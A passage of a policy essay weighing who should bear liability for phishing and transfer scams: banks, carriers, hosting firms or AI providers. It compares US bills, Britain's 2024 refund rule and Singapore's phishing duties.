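Scam bills in Congress tend to be lenient toward technology platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Congress Targets Pig Butchering Scams as Cybercrime Outpaces Policy*. The six that Google is known to support fit that pattern. In *A safer internet*, Google asks governments for incentives such as "good samaritan protections" for firms that act against scams. Google benefits from rules that give it more protections than obligations. Still, the request isn't unreasonable, because a company that blocks suspicious messages will sometimes block an honest business and may be sued for it. US law already gives online services some protection for blocking in good faith.

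Consumer groups want companies to carry more of the responsibility. Winters (2026), testifying for the Consumer Federation of America, cited its research on how generative AI and other lightly regulated products make scams faster and more convincing. The group also sued Meta in April 2026, alleging that the company knowingly allowed scam ads and profited from them. Meta has disputed estimates that a large share of its revenue comes from such ads, according to Biometric Update's *Bipartisan bill to tackle social media scam ads introduced in US Senate*.

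The economic argument for liability is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should pay for that loss. A driver sees one convincing text, while a carrier sees thousands of copies and a bank sees the new phone. If carriers and banks lose nothing when the scam succeeds, they have less reason to spend money stopping it.

Banks would prefer the duty to fall earlier in the chain. In a statement published by Sen. Ruben Gallego's office, Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, backed the Gallego bill because "we need to prevent scams before they ever reach a bank". Banks have an interest in this argument, just as Google has in its own, but Nichols is right that a bank gets involved late, after customers have already given away their card details.

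Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most customers whom a scammer tricks into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, so the bank that gave the scammer an account also has a reason to be careful. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. In the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases the rule covered, according to Britain's payments regulator.

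So the rule gets people their money back, but it is less clear that it reduces fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to such scams rose in the first half of 2025 while the number of cases fell. The protection can also delay honest customers' payments, since British banks can now hold a suspicious transfer for up to four working days.

The British rule would not have covered most of what Outsider's customers allegedly did, because it applies to transfers that victims make themselves. When a thief adds a stolen card to a phone and buys things with it, older rules on unauthorised payments apply. Under those rules American banks already bear much of the loss, yet a passcode sent by text was often enough to add a card to a stranger's phone. The Outsider case is some evidence that liability alone doesn't make banks fix weak security, at least while refunds are cheaper than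 stricter checks.

Singapore's approach is closer to this case. Since December 2024, its banks and carriers have had specific duties against phishing, and a company that neglects them may have to compensate the victim. The bank's conduct is reviewed first, then the carrier's. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss under this scheme. Carriers have to filter SMS messages for known malicious links, but this does little to stop scams sent as encrypted messages.

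The case against liability is strongest for AI providers, because a scammer's request for a web form can look just like an honest one. A company that had to pay whenever it guessed wrong would probably refuse more requests, demand identification or stop serving small customers. Shops and charities would bear most of that burden. Hosting firms also have trouble telling scammers from honest customers when they first sign up.

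The objection is much weaker once a company knows about a particular abuse. A host that has received good evidence of a fake E-ZPass page doesn't have to guess what the page is for, and neither did Google after its investigators found the tutorials. A law could require companies to act on such evidence within a fixed time, make them liable only if they don't, and let customers appeal mistakes. For Outsider, a short deadline for hosts would have mattered more than one for AI providers, because closing a Gemini account leaves the fake page online.
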